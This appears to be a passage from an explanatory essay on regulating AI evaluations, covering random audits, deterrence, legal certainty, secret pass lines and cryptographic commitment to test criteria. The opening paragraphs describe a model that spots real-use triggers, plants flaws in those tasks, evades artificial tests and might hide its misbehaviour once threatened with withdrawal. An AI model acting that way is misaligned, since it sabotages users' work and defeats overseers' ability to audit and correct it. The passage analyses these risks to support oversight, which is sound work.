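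Random audits of real use can still catch such a model, because there is no artificial test for it to recognise. Suppose 1% of its 10,000 real tasks contain such a sign, and it writes a flaw in each of those 100. If auditors check a random 5% of all tasks and notice half of the flaws in them, they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. But they will catch only one flaw in 40 on average, so many others may already be in use when they find the first. That delay might be acceptable for ordinary security flaws, but not for help with a biological weapon. Monitoring also can't reveal a dangerous ability that the model hasn't used.

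The deterrence formula doesn't carry over directly to models either. A fine affects the developer, not the model. The threat of withdrawal would influence a model's behaviour only if the model acted as though it wanted to remain in use. Even then, the model might hide its misbehaviour better instead of stopping it.

### Must developers know the rule?

A common legal objection to undisclosed tests is that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act. This principle, known as legal certainty, is part of EU law, and many other legal systems have a similar one. Manheim also argues that systems chosen by public authorities must meet a higher standard of fairness than private ones.

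The objection has little force against random audits. A taxpayer knows what they owe even if they don't know whether anyone will check their return, and a developer's duty to report honest scores is just as clear. Random questions are also easy to defend if the developer knows what subject they cover and the evaluator uses enough of them to keep differences in difficulty between question sets small.

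The objection is much stronger against a secret or random pass line. If crossing the line brings a fine or prevents a release, a developer can't tell whether it is complying, and two models with the same score may get different results. The objection is stronger still if the regulator chooses the criteria afterwards, because it could then penalise a developer for breaking a rule that didn't exist when the developer acted.

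One reply is that laws often use vague standards instead of exact rules. Ederer and colleagues cite the legal scholar David Weisbach, who argues that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions, for example, is difficult to game because it has no exact limit. But unlike with a secret number, people can see what a vague standard is for, and a court has to explain how it applied the standard.

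A regulator needs less justification for using undisclosed criteria to choose which models to examine further than for using them to impose a penalty. EU law already combines a public compute threshold with some discretion, since the Commission can also designate models below it. The developer of such a model doesn't know in advance exactly where the limit is, but it can find out what duties a designation would bring and can contest the designation.

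If a regulator needs to keep weights or criteria secret until the tests are over, it can decide on them beforehand and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the decision, which is a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal the text itself. Once the regulator publishes the full text, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the regulator didn't change the weights or criteria after seeing the results. Developers would still have had to act without knowing them.
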